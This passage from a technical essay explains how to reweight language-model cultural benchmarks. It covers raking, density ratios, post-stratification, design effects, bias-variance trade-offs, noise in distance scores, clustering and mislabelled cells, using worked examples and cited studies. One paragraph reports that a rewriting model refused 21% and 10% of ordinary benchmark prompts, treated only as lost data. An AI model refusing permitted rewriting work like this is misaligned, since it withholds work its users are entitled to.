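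*Zero patterns in multi-way binary contingency tables with uniform margins* (2025) shows that with three classifications, such as region, topic and question format, raking keeps the odds ratios within each level of the third classification but generally changes those in the pooled table. A researcher who checks only the pooled table of regions and topics may wrongly conclude that the raking has failed.

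### Regression as a source of weights

Linear regression is another method that uses only the totals. The researcher predicts the marks from region and topic, computes the prediction for each cell and averages the predictions, weighting them by target share. Lee gives the formula that converts this average into weights on the individual observations. In the example with two regions and two topics, the formula gives the four cells weights of 36.5, 13.5, 13.5 and 36.5, close to the raked values, and each region and each topic totals 50.

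Unlike raking weights, regression weights can be negative, and a correct answer to a probe with a negative weight would lower the score. Logistic regression seems better suited to right-or-wrong marks because it keeps predictions between 0 and 1. However, its predictions don't change in proportion to the marks, so no fixed set of weights reproduces its result. Lee therefore defines each weight by how much the overall estimate changes when one answer changes slightly. These weights depend on the answers, so two models that took the same test would get different ones. Weights that depend only on coverage are easier to defend when comparing models.

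### Weights estimated by a model

Sometimes the probes don't fall into obvious cells, or so many features matter that nearly every cell would be empty. If the researcher has a reference set, such as a sample of real user requests, a statistical model can estimate how common each kind of probe is in the reference set and in the test. The weight of a probe x is the density ratio

w(x) = (density of x in the reference set) / (density of x in the test).

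The inverse-coverage weight is the simplest case, in which x records only the cell. Estimating the two densities separately is hard for text, so a researcher can train a classifier to distinguish the reference set from the test set. If the sets are equally large and the classifier assigns a probe probability p of coming from the reference set, p / (1 − p) estimates the density ratio. In the four-region example, a reference set of 1,000 requests with equal regional shares would have 250 about region D, and the test has ten. The correct probability for D is therefore 250/260, and the weight is 250/10 = 25, as before.

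These probabilities are called propensity scores. Like density ratios, they work only if the two sets overlap, meaning that every kind of probe in the reference set has some chance of appearing in the test. Sarig and colleagues give the example of a survey about North America that interviews people only in the United States. Those respondents are unlikely to represent Canadians, however much is known about them. In a grid, a missing country shows up as an empty cell, but a classifier may hide the gap by giving large weights to the probes that look most similar.

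#### Predicting a score on another benchmark

In *Importance Sampling is All You Need*, Shi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used density ratios to predict a model's score on a new programming benchmark from its results on an existing one. The method turns each prompt into a list of numbers and fits a separate neural network to each benchmark's prompts. The networks estimate how likely each old prompt would be in the new benchmark and in the old one. The prompt's weight is the first likelihood divided by the second, and the predicted score is the weighted mean of the old scores. The method caps the weights at their 90th percentile so that a few prompts don't dominate.

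Shi and colleagues tested the method on four CodeLlama models, using a benchmark of 1,140 prompts to predict results on a combined set of 992 prompts from other benchmarks, and vice versa. For CodeBLEU, which measures how closely a model's program resembles a reference solution, the average error was about 1.1 percentage points. They tested pass@1, the share of programs that work on the first attempt, on only one of the models, and the error was about two points.

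These small errors are weak evidence that the weights made much difference. Linear regression, one of the comparison methods, had an average error of 1.7 points, and each model's errors in the two directions were equal in size and opposite in sign. An unweighted average of the old scores would produce the same pattern, because swapping two benchmarks reverses the sign of the gap between them. If that is the explanation, the two benchmarks were already within about two points of each other on average, so the weights had little to correct compared with the 9.9-point gap in the four-region example.

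The method also needs a lot of data. When both sets had only 100 prompts, Shi and colleagues found errors of up to 17 points. They warn that overlap is hard to achieve across domains or languages, and they did not test such cases. Pairing a cultural probe set that is mostly about Western countries with a worldwide reference set would be such a case.

#### Comparing countries after reweighting respondents

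Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, applied propensity weights to cultural alignment but reweighted people rather than probes. They compared the answers of ten language models with those of 50,116 respondents to the European Social Survey in 30 countries. Alignment was highest in Sweden and lowest in Bulgaria, a difference of 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Such a difference could reflect demographics rather than culture, because the models agreed more with educated and wealthy people, and some countries have more of them. To test this, Wightman and colleagues trained a classifier to predict a respondent's country from fifteen characteristics, including education, income, age and religion. They multiplied each respondent's survey weight by 1 / p, where p is the probability the classifier assigned to the respondent's actual country. A respondent whose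 characteristics are unusual for the country but common elsewhere therefore counts for more. After weighting, every country should have roughly the same mix of characteristics as the whole sample.

Reweighting hardly changed the differences between countries. The standard deviation of the country averages fell by 1% to 15%, depending on the model. The mix of residents, at least as measured by those fifteen characteristics, therefore explains little of the gap. However, the reweighting was imperfect and left some differences in that mix, especially in religious denomination.

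Overlap was a problem for some countries. The classifier recognised countries well, so some respondents had very low probabilities and therefore very large weights. Wightman and colleagues raised every probability below 0.01 to 0.01, which affected 4.6% of respondents. With this rule, Israel's score was close to the average. When they instead dropped the respondents with low probabilities, Israel stayed about 0.02 below the average, near its original position. The overall conclusion was the same under both rules.

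A test builder could use the same method on probes. If the questions about one region are mostly about food and those about another are mostly about religion, the regional scores are hard to compare. A classifier could predict a probe's region from its topic, format and length, and weights based on those predictions would give all the regions a similar mix of these features. The classifier's inputs should exclude place names and dishes, which would identify almost every region and leave no overlap.

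### Post-stratifying generated prompts by difficulty

Cells can be defined by difficulty as well as by region or topic. Truong, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) did this in *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* to correct for prompts that had dropped out of a generated test set. To test whether writing style affects a model's score, they had language models rewrite the questions of three benchmarks in the style of 1,200 invented people. Some prompts dropped out because a second step removed rewrites that no longer contained the information needed for the answer. Others were lost because one of the rewriting models refused 21% of the prompts in a test of common sense and 10% of those in a test of programming.

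Losses like these can make a test easier. If hard questions are more difficult to rewrite, fewer of them remain, and the average score rises even though the model has not improved. Truong and colleagues raise this as a possibility and do not report observing it. As a precaution, they sorted the original questions into ten groups by the average score of ten models on each question. They then averaged the results for the rewritten questions within each group and weighted each group by its share of the original benchmark.

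Suppose half of the original questions are easy and half are hard, and a model scores 0.90 on the easy ones and 0.30 on the hard ones. If 90% of the easy questions and 60% of the hard ones remain, the unweighted mean score on the remaining questions is 0.66. Giving each group half of the weight restores the original average of 0.60.

This correction balances difficulty but not personas. Within each difficulty group, a persona counts in proportion to the number of its rewritten prompts that passed the filter, so the writing styles that the filter rejects most often count least. Weighting every style equally would require target shares for the personas as well.

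Builders of cultural tests often filter generated probes too, for example by removing those on which local reviewers disagree. Difficulty groups could help them, but Truong and colleagues could take the target mix of difficulty from the original benchmark, and builders who generate probes from scratch have no such standard. One option is to run several models on all the drafts before filtering and group the drafts by average score. But drafts with wrong reference answers would look hard, so restoring the original share of hard probes would give too much weight to the hard probes that remain.

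### Scores that are not averages

For correlations and distances between distributions, a researcher can bring in the weights in two ways, which answer different questions.

One is to put the weights inside the formula. For a correlation between the model's figures x_i and the population's figures y_i, with weighted means x̄ and ȳ, the formula becomes

r = Σ_i w_i (x_i − x̄)(y_i − ȳ) / √[Σ_i w_i (x_i − x̄)² × Σ_i w_i (y_i − ȳ)²].

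The other method is to compute a separate correlation in each cell and average the correlations, weighting each by its cell's target share. Suppose a country's residents support two policies on religion and two on the environment at the following levels, and a model estimates those levels.

| Policy | Population in favour | Model's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Religion 1 | 20% | 30% |
| Religion 2 | 30% | 20% |
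| Environment 1 | 70% | 80% |
| Environment 2 | 80% | 70% |

Across all four policies, with equal weights, the correlation is 0.92. The model correctly predicts that the environmental policies are much more popular than the religious ones, but it reverses the order within each topic, so both within-topic correlations are −1, and so is their average. The pooled correlation measures how well the model predicts the broad pattern of opinion, and the within-topic average measures how well it predicts the finer distinctions.

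Only the pooled correlation needs weights on individual policies. If religion should carry 80% of the total weight, its two policies get 0.4 each and the two environmental policies get 0.1 each. The pooled correlation then falls to 0.88. The average of the within-topic correlations stays at −1 for any target shares.

For the rank correlation that Rystrøm and colleagues used, the pooled figure with equal weights is 0.60. To weight it, the researcher can replace the percentages with their ranks and use the same formula. Some versions also use the weights to compute the ranks, which can give a different result, so the researcher should state which version was used when reporting the score.

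Distances between distributions raise the same issue, and the average over cells is usually more informative. Suppose 60% of people in each of two regions agree with a statement, while a model's answers imply 80% in one region and 40% in the other. If the regions have equal shares, the model's pooled figure is 60%, so its distance from the population is zero. The distance within each region is 20 points, and so is the average. Pooling hides these errors because they cancel. For this kind of distance, the pooled value can never be larger than the average over cells. To test whether a model matches each culture, researchers should therefore average the distances. To test whether its answers match the combined population, they should pool both distributions with the same weights and then compare them.

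In the European study, Wightman and colleagues score a model's alignment with a country by computing how far the model's answer is from each respondent's answer, converting each distance into a score between 0 and 1, and averaging the scores. Respondent weights can therefore be added without changing the formula. However, the average also depends on how much people disagree with one another. On a five-point scale, a model that always answers 3 gets a perfect score in a country where everyone answers 3, but 0.6 in a country where half the people answer 1 and half answer 5, although the average answer is 3 in both. No choice of weights for the two countries would remove this difference, because it comes from how the score treats disagreement within each country.

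## When reweighting adds more noise than it removes bias

In the four-region example, equal shares remove the bias but make a quarter of the score depend on region D's ten probes. If the model happens to get two more of those ten right, the composite score rises by 0.05, while the plain mean would rise by only 0.002. Weighting is worthwhile if it removes more bias than it adds noise, and we can calculate both for this example.

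### The variance of the post-stratified mean

Suppose the probes in cell h are independent draws from the supply of possible probes for that cell, and a single mark has variance σ_h². The average of n_h marks then has variance σ_h²/n_h. The post-stratified mean multiplies this average by the target share W_h, which multiplies its variance by W_h². The cells are independent of one another, so their variances add up:

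variance of the post-stratified mean = Σ_h W_h² × σ_h²/n_h.

The plain mean has the same formula with the coverage n_h/n in place of W_h. For right-or-wrong marks, σ_h² equals μ_h × (1 − μ_h), which is 0.16 in region A and 0.25 in region D.

| Region | Probes | σ_h² | Variance added to plain mean (millionths) | Variance added to post-stratified mean (millionths) | Share of post-stratified variance |
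|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 | 0.16 | 96 | 17 | 1% |
| B | 300 | 0.21 | 63 | 44 | 2% |
| C | 90 | 0.24 | 22 | 167 | 9% |
| D | 10 | 0.25 | 2.5 | 1,563 | 87% |
| All | 1,000 | | 183 | 1,790 | 100% |

The standard error is the square root of the total, so it rises from 0.014 to 0.042. A 95% confidence interval then extends about eight points on either side of the composite score, compared with less than three for the plain mean.

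Doubling the probes about region A from 600 to 1,200 would barely change the standard error of 0.042, whereas adding ten about region D would reduce it to 0.032.

The researcher has to estimate σ_h² from the marks, which is hard in a cell with few probes. If a model answers all ten probes about D correctly, the sample variance of the marks is zero, and the formula treats the model's score in D as known exactly. The standard error of the composite then appears to be 0.015. Yet a model with a true score of 0.74 in D would get ten out of ten about one time in twenty. *AMLworld-Compact* (2026), which evaluates language models on a sample of financial transactions, has the same problem in groups where every sampled prediction is positive. The estimated variance there is zero, although the predictions on unsampled transactions could differ.

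One safeguard is an error bound that doesn't use the estimated variance. *CleanScore* (2026), a method for auditing benchmarks, gives one for values between −1 and 1. With a probability of at least 1 − α, the error of the weighted estimate is no larger than

√(2 × log(2/α) × Σ_h W_h²/n_h).

For marks between 0 and 1, the bound is half as wide. In the example, it is ±0.116 at the 95% level, compared with ±0.083 from the standard error. The bound is conservative, but it doesn't narrow when ten answers are identical.

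### Design effect and effective sample size

The statistician Leslie Kish proposed a simpler measure of the cost of weighting, which requires only the weights. *weightflow* (2026), which describes survey-weighting software, gives his formulas as

design effect = 1 + CV² = n × Σ_i w_i² / (Σ_i w_i)²

effective sample size = n / design effect,

where CV is the standard deviation of the weights divided by their mean. For inverse-coverage weights, the design effect simplifies to n × Σ_h W_h²/n_h. In the example this is 0.10 + 0.21 + 0.69 + 6.25 = 7.3, and the effective sample size is 138. By this measure, weighting makes the 1,000 probes about as informative as 138 equally weighted ones.

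Region D accounts for 6.25 of the design effect of 7.3. *The Global Representativeness Index* (2026), a study of how well surveys represent the world's population, states that doubling the ratio of target share to sample share quadruples a group's contribution to the design effect. This is true if the target share doubles. If coverage halves instead, the contribution only doubles, so cutting D to five probes would raise its contribution to about 12.5.

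The actual variance ratio in the example is 1,790 / 183 = 9.8, which is higher than the 7.3 given by Kish's formula. The formula assumes that every mark has the same variance and, as Sarig and colleagues note, that the weights are unrelated to the outcome, but neither assumption holds here. The probes in region D have the largest weights, and the model does worst there. Its score of 0.50 also gives right-or-wrong marks their largest possible variance, so these probes are the noisiest. The formula can also overestimate the variance ratio. If the model scored 0.95 in D, the ratio would be 2.9, but Kish's design effect would still be 7.3.

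Kish's measure is still useful because a researcher can compute it before scoring any model. It shows how much precision each choice of target would cost:

| Target | Composite score | Kish's design effect | Effective sample size | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected users | 0.725 | 1.2 | 822 | 0.016 |
| Population | 0.640 | 5.7 | 175 | 0.037 |
| Equal shares per region | 0.650 | 7.3 | 138 | 0.042 |
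| Equal shares per cultural cluster | 0.617 | 12.5 | 80 | 0.056 |

Weighting by expected users adds little noise because each region's share of expected users is close to its share of the probes. Weighting clusters equally gives region D a third of the total weight, which is too much for an estimate based on only ten probes.

Research on training language models offers some evidence that a low effective sample size is a useful warning. In *Stable Asynchrony*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied training in which a model learns from answers produced by an older version of itself. Weights can in theory correct for the mismatch between the two versions, but a few heavily weighted answers may dominate an update. They found that the effective sample size fell before training collapsed, and they made training more stable by taking smaller steps when it was low.

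### When weighting lowers the total error

Variance is only part of the error. The mean squared error is the average squared difference between an estimate and the true value, and it equals the squared bias plus the variance. If the post-stratified mean is unbiased, weighting lowers the mean squared error when

(bias of the plain mean)² > variance of the weighted mean − variance of the plain mean.

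Weighting passes this test easily with the original scores. If the model instead scores 0.76, 0.75, 0.74 and 0.72 in regions A to D, the target is 0.7425 and the plain mean has an expected value of 0.7548, so the bias is only 0.012.

| | Original scores | Nearly flat scores |
|---|---|---|
| Bias of plain mean | 0.099 | 0.012 |
| Standard error of plain mean | 0.014 | 0.014 |
| Standard error of weighted mean | 0.042 | 0.038 |
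| Root mean squared error, plain | 0.100 | 0.018 |
| Root mean squared error, weighted | 0.042 | 0.038 |
| Random probes with the same error, plain | 23 | 568 |
| Random probes with the same error, weighted | 127 | 132 |

Weighting cuts the typical error by more than half in the first case and doubles it in the second, even though both cases have the same coverage and weights.

The last two rows use the bias-adjusted effective sample size from *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021), which is the number of random draws from the target population whose average would have the same mean squared error as the estimate. With the original scores, the plain mean of 1,000 probes is no more accurate than the average of 23 probes drawn at random with equal regional shares. Kish's effective sample size for the plain mean would be the full 1,000 because it ignores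 bias.

The researcher can also calculate how large the bias has to be before weighting helps. If all marks have roughly the same standard deviation σ, the break-even bias is

σ × √((design effect − 1) / n).

With σ = 0.5, the largest possible value for right-or-wrong marks, this is 0.040 in the example. The bias is at most 0.40 times the spread between the highest and lowest regional scores, as explained earlier. So if the regions differ by less than about ten percentage points, weighting them equally is unlikely to reduce the error for this probe set.

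The number of probes also matters, because a larger set reduces variance but not bias. With the nearly flat scores, weighting would start to reduce total error at about 8,400 probes in the same proportions.

#### Why weighting can cost more or less than it seems

When standard errors are too small, weighting seems to add less noise than it does. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40 to 60% too small. If that were true of every cell in the example, the break-even bias would be about 0.07 to 0.10, and even the original bias of 0.099 might not justify weighting. Correlated probes, such as several about the same festival, are one possible cause of standard errors that are too small.

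Weighting may also remove less bias than the researcher expects. *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data* (2026) describes a simulation study of Korean election polls in which weighting by region, sex and age group barely reduced the systematic bias, because those variables didn't explain enough of how people voted. Similarly, if a model's mistakes depend mainly on the topic of a probe, weights based only on region add variance and remove little bias.

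In *Does weighting for nonresponse increase the variance of survey means?*, Little and Vartivarian (2005) therefore argue that the most important property of a weighting variable is that it predicts the outcome. They also point out that weighting can reduce variance. Suppose a generator picks one of two regions at random for each of 100 probes, and a model scores 0.95 in one region and 0.05 in the other. The plain mean varies between runs with the number of probes about the higher-scoring region, and its standard error is 0.050. Giving each region half the weight removes that variation and lowers the standard error to about 0.022. This benefit is small in the four-region example, where the main problem is a cell with ten probes.

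### Estimating the bias from the same thin cells

The rule requires the bias of the plain mean, which the researcher doesn't know. The obvious estimate is the observed gap between the plain and weighted means, but region D's ten answers largely determine that gap as well. Its variance is

Σ_h (n_h/n − W_h)² × σ_h²/n_h,

which gives a standard error of 0.039 with the original scores and 0.035 with the nearly flat ones. The expected gap of 0.099 is about two and a half times its standard error, so most test sets would show clearly that weighting is needed. With the nearly flat scores, the expected gap is 0.012, about a third of its standard error. The observed gap could easily be anywhere from −0.06 to 0.08.

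A researcher who treats the observed gap as the bias will therefore weight too often. By a normal approximation, this rule would choose wrongly in about 34% of test sets with the nearly flat scores and 7% with the original scores. Subtracting the gap's variance from the squared gap gives a less biased estimate of the squared bias. This changes the error rates to about 18% and 14%, which are closer together, but the rule is still unreliable with ten probes in the decisive cell.

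*Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) derives a general version of this problem. It estimates a method's error by comparing the method's results with the Horvitz–Thompson estimate from the same sample. Before a final correction, this understates the Horvitz–Thompson estimate's own error by its entire variance, because the estimate is compared with itself. The error of a method that uses none of the sample's labels is overstated by the same amount. Similarly, in the nearly flat case, judging the plain mean by its distance from the weighted mean would make its typical error look like 0.037 instead of 0.018, about the same as the weighted mean's 0.038.

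Looking at how much the regional scores differ doesn't solve the problem, because noise also exaggerates the differences. The four nearly flat scores have a standard deviation of 0.017, but the regional averages from this probe set would typically have one of about 0.078. The slides of *Artificial Intelligence/Operations Research Workshop 2 Report Out* (2023) trace the usual correction to a 1954 paper by the statistician William Cochran. The correction subtracts the average sampling variance of the groups from the variance between them. Here it gives 0.0061 − 0.0058 = 0.0003, which is right on average but far from exact in any single test.

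This correction can change a study's conclusion. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) showed that many common measures of how unequally a model performs across social groups are too high on average. In a real dataset, the uncorrected measures indicated statistically significant differences between groups, but the differences were no longer significant after correction.

Survey researchers can sometimes check independently whether weighting has worked. Lohr, Riddles and Morganstein (2016), in *Tests for evaluating nonresponse bias in surveys*, consider variables known for everyone selected for a survey, including those who didn't respond. Researchers can use the full sample to calculate an approximately unbiased estimate for such a variable, then compare it with the weighted estimate from respondents alone. A test builder with generated probes usually has no complete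 list to compare against. A reasonable alternative is to calculate the break-even bias before scoring and then judge whether earlier results on similar probes make a bias that large plausible.

### Distance scores are too high in small cells

Noise can push an accuracy score up or down, but it raises a distance score on average, because a distance can't be negative.

Suppose half the people in region D agree with a set of statements, and the model would also agree half the time over an unlimited supply of probes. The model is then perfectly aligned by this measure. But with only ten answers, it will often agree four or six times, or even three or seven. If p̂ is the observed share of agreement, p the model's true share and q the population's share, the expected squared distance is

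E[(p̂ − q)²] = (p − q)² + σ²/n.

For the perfectly aligned model, the first term is zero and the second is 0.25 / 10 = 0.025. The square root of 0.025 is 0.16, so the model typically appears about 16 points away from the population. With region A's 600 probes, it would appear only 2 points away. A researcher comparing the two regions could easily conclude that the model is better aligned with A than with D.

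Weighting magnifies the inflation. If the model were perfectly aligned in all four regions, with half of the people agreeing in each, the average squared distance would be 0.001 when the regions are weighted by coverage and 0.0073 when they are weighted equally, or about 0.03 and 0.09 as distances. With equal target shares and equal variances, weighting multiplies the inflation in squared distance by exactly Kish's design effect, which is 7.3 here.

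This applies when the researcher calculates a share for each cell and then measures how far that share is from the population's. If the score instead averages a separate distance for each probe, the inflation depends on how many times the model answers each probe, not on the number of probes in the cell.

For squared distances, the researcher can subtract an estimate of the inflation, p̂ × (1 − p̂) / (n − 1). If the model agrees with seven of the ten statements, the squared distance is 0.040, the correction is 0.023 and the corrected value is 0.017. If it agrees with exactly five, the corrected value is −0.028. Negative values should stay in the average over cells, even though a true squared distance can't be negative, because replacing them with zero would bring back some of the upward bias.

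#### Distances between full distributions

Scores that compare whole distributions of answers have a similar problem. *Exposing Diversity Bias in Deep Generative Models* (2026) explains that entropy, a measure of how spread out answers are, is too low on average when estimated from a finite sample. For a question with r options and n answers, the shortfall is about (r − 1) / (2n). The Jensen–Shannon divergence, a common measure of the difference between two distributions, is calculated from entropies, and this error makes it too high on average. On a five-option question, a perfectly aligned model with ten answers would get a divergence of roughly 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, even if the researcher knew the population's answers exactly. With 600 answers, it would get about 0.001.

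Chae, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Divergence Preservation*, had to account for noise when they tested whether simulated survey respondents differ between countries as much as real people do. They measured how far each country's answers diverged from the average over countries, weighting every country equally. Each simulated country had 300 respondents, while the real samples from the World Values Survey had between 1,003 and 2,596. When they resampled the respondents to estimate uncertainty, the resampling added noise that raised the measured differences between countries, particularly in the smaller simulated samples.

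Noise would inflate the divergence that Chae and colleagues measured between countries, so it casts more doubt on their high figures than on their low ones. Simulated people with detailed invented biographies showed only 14 to 59% of the real divergence, and noise can't explain that shortfall. Prompts that named only the country produced 184 to 501% of the real divergence. Noise could exaggerate that result, but the researchers estimate that its effect was ten to a hundred times smaller than the gap.

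Researchers can use permutation to correct distances that have no simple formula. *UnpredictaBench* (2026), which tests whether models can produce random values from a given distribution, does this for the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one set of values has to move to match another. The benchmark pools the two sets, splits the pool at random 999 times and calculates the distance between the halves each time. It then subtracts the average of these distances, which is the distance chance alone would produce, from the observed distance. This works best when the true distance is small. If the distributions are far apart, noise adds little to the distance and the subtraction removes too much. In a cultural test, the researcher should correct the distance within each cell before averaging the cells by target share.

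### A benchmark that kept its noisier weights

In *MÖVE*, Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026) faced the same trade-off with a benchmark for the German public sector. They tested 39 models on German-language tasks, including summarisation, question answering and topic extraction. Most tasks combine several datasets of very different sizes. One of their own summarisation sets has 40 samples, while the public ones have more than 800. The datasets are therefore comparable to cells, although they differ in source and subject rather than culture.

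MÖVE gives every dataset in a task the same weight. Dalerci and colleagues also tried weighting the datasets by size, which made the confidence intervals 56 to 68% narrower. This implies that equal weights multiplied the variance by about five to ten, a range that includes the factor of 9.8 in the four-region example.

The narrower intervals also separated the models better. In question answering, 16 models shared the top tier under equal weights because their intervals overlapped with the leader's. Size-based weights reduced that tier to four models. In topic extraction, the top tier shrank from seven models to one.

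Dalerci and colleagues still kept the equal weights, mainly because weighting by size would let existing datasets dominate the result and dilute the smaller sets they had built to represent German public administration. They also wanted to limit the effect of contamination, which occurs when a model has seen public test questions in training. They acknowledge the second reason is precautionary, since they did not check any model for contamination on the public datasets.

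The first reason is stronger, because size-based weights would narrow the interval around an estimate of a different quantity. There is also some evidence that the small datasets matter. When Dalerci and colleagues left out their own data, the scores of 30 of the 39 models changed significantly in summarisation, and 23 did in question answering. But the model rankings stayed similar, with rank correlations of 0.91 and 0.88. They also say that real differences between subjects are hard to tell from noise in the smallest sets, and note that expanding those sets is the preferable solution.

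### Comparing two models on the same probes

Checking whether confidence intervals overlap is a poor way to compare models tested on the same probes. If a probe is unusually hard, both models will probably get it wrong, and the shared effect of its difficulty should not count as uncertainty about which model is better. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) therefore recommends calculating the standard error from the differences between the models' scores on each question. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) explains that this paired standard error is smaller than the unpaired one when the two models' scores are positively correlated. According to a study by Wang, summarised in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, paired analysis can be several times more powerful.

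With weights, the researcher averages the differences within each cell and then averages the cells by target share. The variance is

Σ_h W_h² × (variance of the differences in cell h) / n_h.

Both models need the same weights.

The second model scores 0.82, 0.70, 0.50 and 0.30 in the four regions. With equal shares, the first model leads by 0.650 − 0.580 = 0.070. The standard error of this lead is 0.058 if the two scores are treated as independent. A paired comparison lowers it to 0.041 if the models' marks have a correlation of 0.5 within each region. The lead is then 1.7 standard errors instead of 1.2, still short of the usual threshold of about 2. Region D accounts for 86% of the remaining variance, so pairing doesn't make up for having only ten probes there.

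Pairing doesn't correct for uneven coverage either. The two plain means still differ by only −0.001 on average. The bias of this difference is

Σ_h (n_h/n − W_h) × (difference between the models' true scores in cell h).

When comparing models, the value of weighting depends on how much the difference between them varies across cells. Here the difference ranges from −0.02 in region A to 0.20 in region D, so the unweighted difference has a bias of −0.071 and weighting is worthwhile.

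Weighting would be a mistake if the second model were instead exactly five points worse than the first in every region. Each model's plain mean would still be 0.099 too high, but the biases would cancel, leaving the correct difference of 0.05. With the same correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the plain difference would be 0.014, small enough to show clearly that the first model is better. The standard error of the weighted difference would be 0.042, too large to tell the models apart.

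## When the probes inside a cell do not represent it

Weighting magnifies any fault in a thin cell's probes, as the ten New Year questions about region D showed. The effect can be large in a дataset like SimpleQA, which has 4,326 factual questions. Zahra and colleagues found that 128 of its 362 questions about the Global South concern Colombia, and that 117 of those 128 ask for the founding date of a municipality. These 117 questions are 2.7% of the whole set but 32% of the Global South questions. If a researcher gave the Global South half of the total weight, each of its questions would count about six times as much as before, and the founding-date questions would make up 16% of the score (0.5 × 117/362).

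If a model gets 10% of the founding dates right and 50% of the other Global South questions, its Global South score is 37% instead of 50%. The founding dates lower the plain mean by 1.1 percentage points and the reweighted score by 6.5.

Zahra and colleagues trace these questions to a single contributor, probably correctly, but the evidence is indirect. In *SimpleQA Verified*, a cleaned-up version of the benchmark, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) counted 119 such questions and also suspected one person, but noted that OpenAI had released no contributor IDs. Counting sources can mislead in the same way as counting countries. Only 159 of the benchmark's 15,401 source links go to Wikipedia in a language other than English, and 72 of those go to Spanish articles on Colombian municipalities.

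### How many probes a cluster is worth

A model that doesn't know when one small Colombian town was founded probably doesn't know the date for the next one either. The divisor in the formula for related countries applies here too, with m probes per cluster and a correlation of ρ between their marks:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ.

With 117 probes and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 59, so the founding dates carry about as much information as two independent probes. Adding more towns would hardly help, because the effective number of probes approaches 1/ρ, or two, as m grows.

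No study has measured ρ for founding dates, but *Adding Error Bars to Evals* reports standard errors for three benchmarks with and without an adjustment for clustering. The squared ratio of the adjusted to the unadjusted error is the design effect, from which we can estimate ρ for those benchmarks.

| Benchmark | What a cluster shares | Questions per cluster | Ratio of standard errors | Implied ρ |
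|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | A passage of text | 16 | 3.05 | 0.54 |
| MGSM | A maths problem, in ten languages | 10 | 1.88 | 0.28 |
| RACE-H | A passage of text | 3.3 | 1.10 | 0.09 |

The last column is based on equal cluster sizes within each benchmark, so it overstates ρ if the sizes vary. A value of 0.5 is therefore towards the high end, though questions about founding dates have more in common with each other than most questions about a shared passage do.

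Probes that a language model writes from one template or seed form clusters too. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) is a test of cultural values built this way. Gemini 2.5 Flash drafted short scenarios, three experts accepted 91 of them, and these became the seeds for the rest of a set of 225 (one is an accidental duplicate). If every seed led to the same number of scenarios and ρ were 0.5 within each family of scenarios from one seed, the 225 would give as much information as about 130 independent ones. Didenko and colleagues treat each scenario as a separate unit and don't adjust for shared seeds. They do adjust for repeated answers. Most models answered each scenario 30 times with almost no variation, and treating a model's 6,750 answers as independent would make the standard errors about 5.5 times too small.

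Clustering increases the standard error of the composite score most when it occurs in heavily weighted cells. If region D's ten probes in the four-region example came from two templates, five from each, with ρ = 0.5, they would be equivalent to 3.3 independent probes, and the standard error would rise from 0.042 to 0.070. If instead region A's 600 probes came in clusters of ten with the same correlation, the standard error would rise only to 0.043.

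To estimate a cell's clustered standard error, the researcher adds up the marks' deviations from the cell mean within each cluster, squares each cluster's total, sums the squares, takes the square root, and divides by the number of probes. With few clusters the estimate tends to be too small. Didenko and colleagues cite a common minimum of about 50 clusters, and region D has two. For small sets of questions, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) considers a Bayesian model in which each group of questions has its own accuracy, which varies around an overall accuracy.

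Even a good clustered standard error assumes that the templates are a fair sample of possible templates. If a generator writes only about New Year and weddings, a wider interval will not correct the score.

### Wrong labels flood the thin cells

Somebody, or some program, has to assign each probe to a cell. Suppose the labeller wrongly assigns 5% of region A's 600 probes to region D. Those 30 probes outnumber D's own ten by three to one. The model scores 0.80 on the strays and 0.50 on the genuine probes, so D's apparent score becomes

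(30 × 0.80 + 10 × 0.50) / 40 = 0.725.

With equal regional shares, the expected composite score rises from 0.650 to 0.706. The labelling errors thus bring back more than half of the 0.099 bias that weighting was supposed to remove. They also hide the problem, because D now seems to have 40 probes. Kish's design effect for unequal weights falls from 7.3 to 2.6, and the calculated standard error falls from 0.042 to 0.023, so the score looks more reliable even though it is less accurate.

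Even a much better labeller would distort D's score. With an error rate of 0.5%, it would put three of A's probes in D and raise D's score to 0.57. Mistakes in the other direction affect the scores less, because moving one of D's probes into A barely changes A's score, though it leaves D with even fewer probes.

Overall accuracy is therefore a poor guide to a labeller's quality, since one that never used the label D would be right on about 99% of the probes. The same problem arises in Zahra and colleagues' audit, which coded whether each question left out the Global South or framed it in colonial terms. GPT-5.6-Terra agreed with the automated coding on 88.5% of a sample of 52 questions, but that coding marked only 7.9% of the full benchmark, so a program that never marked anything would have agreed about as often. Two human coders making the same judgement agreed less than chance would predict,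 even after discussing their disputes (a Krippendorff's alpha of −0.40, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Assigning a question to a country is presumably easier, but many probes about migration, religion or shared festivals don't clearly belong to one country.

Some labelling errors are clerical. GYROval measures two value dimensions, but its released file spells each one's name two ways, so a script that groups scenarios by label would produce four groups.

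### Dividing weight among near-duplicates

A researcher who finds 117 near-duplicates can delete most of them or make them share their weight. *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (Berriaud, 2025) gives three conditions for sharing. In effect, interchangeable items should be treated alike, a slight change to an item should change the weights only slightly, and adding copies of an item should not increase its influence.

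Lin and Lin (2026), in *Balance of Benchmarks*, use inverse-density weighting. An embedding model turns each item's description into a vector, and the angle between two vectors gives the distance d between the items. The unscaled weight of item i is

u_i = 1 / Σ_j k(d_ij), with k(d) = exp(−d² / (2h²)).

The similarity k is 1 for identical items and near 0 for unrelated ones, and the bandwidth h sets how close two items must be to share weight. The sum includes the item itself, so an isolated item gets a weight of 1 and two identical items get 1/2 each.

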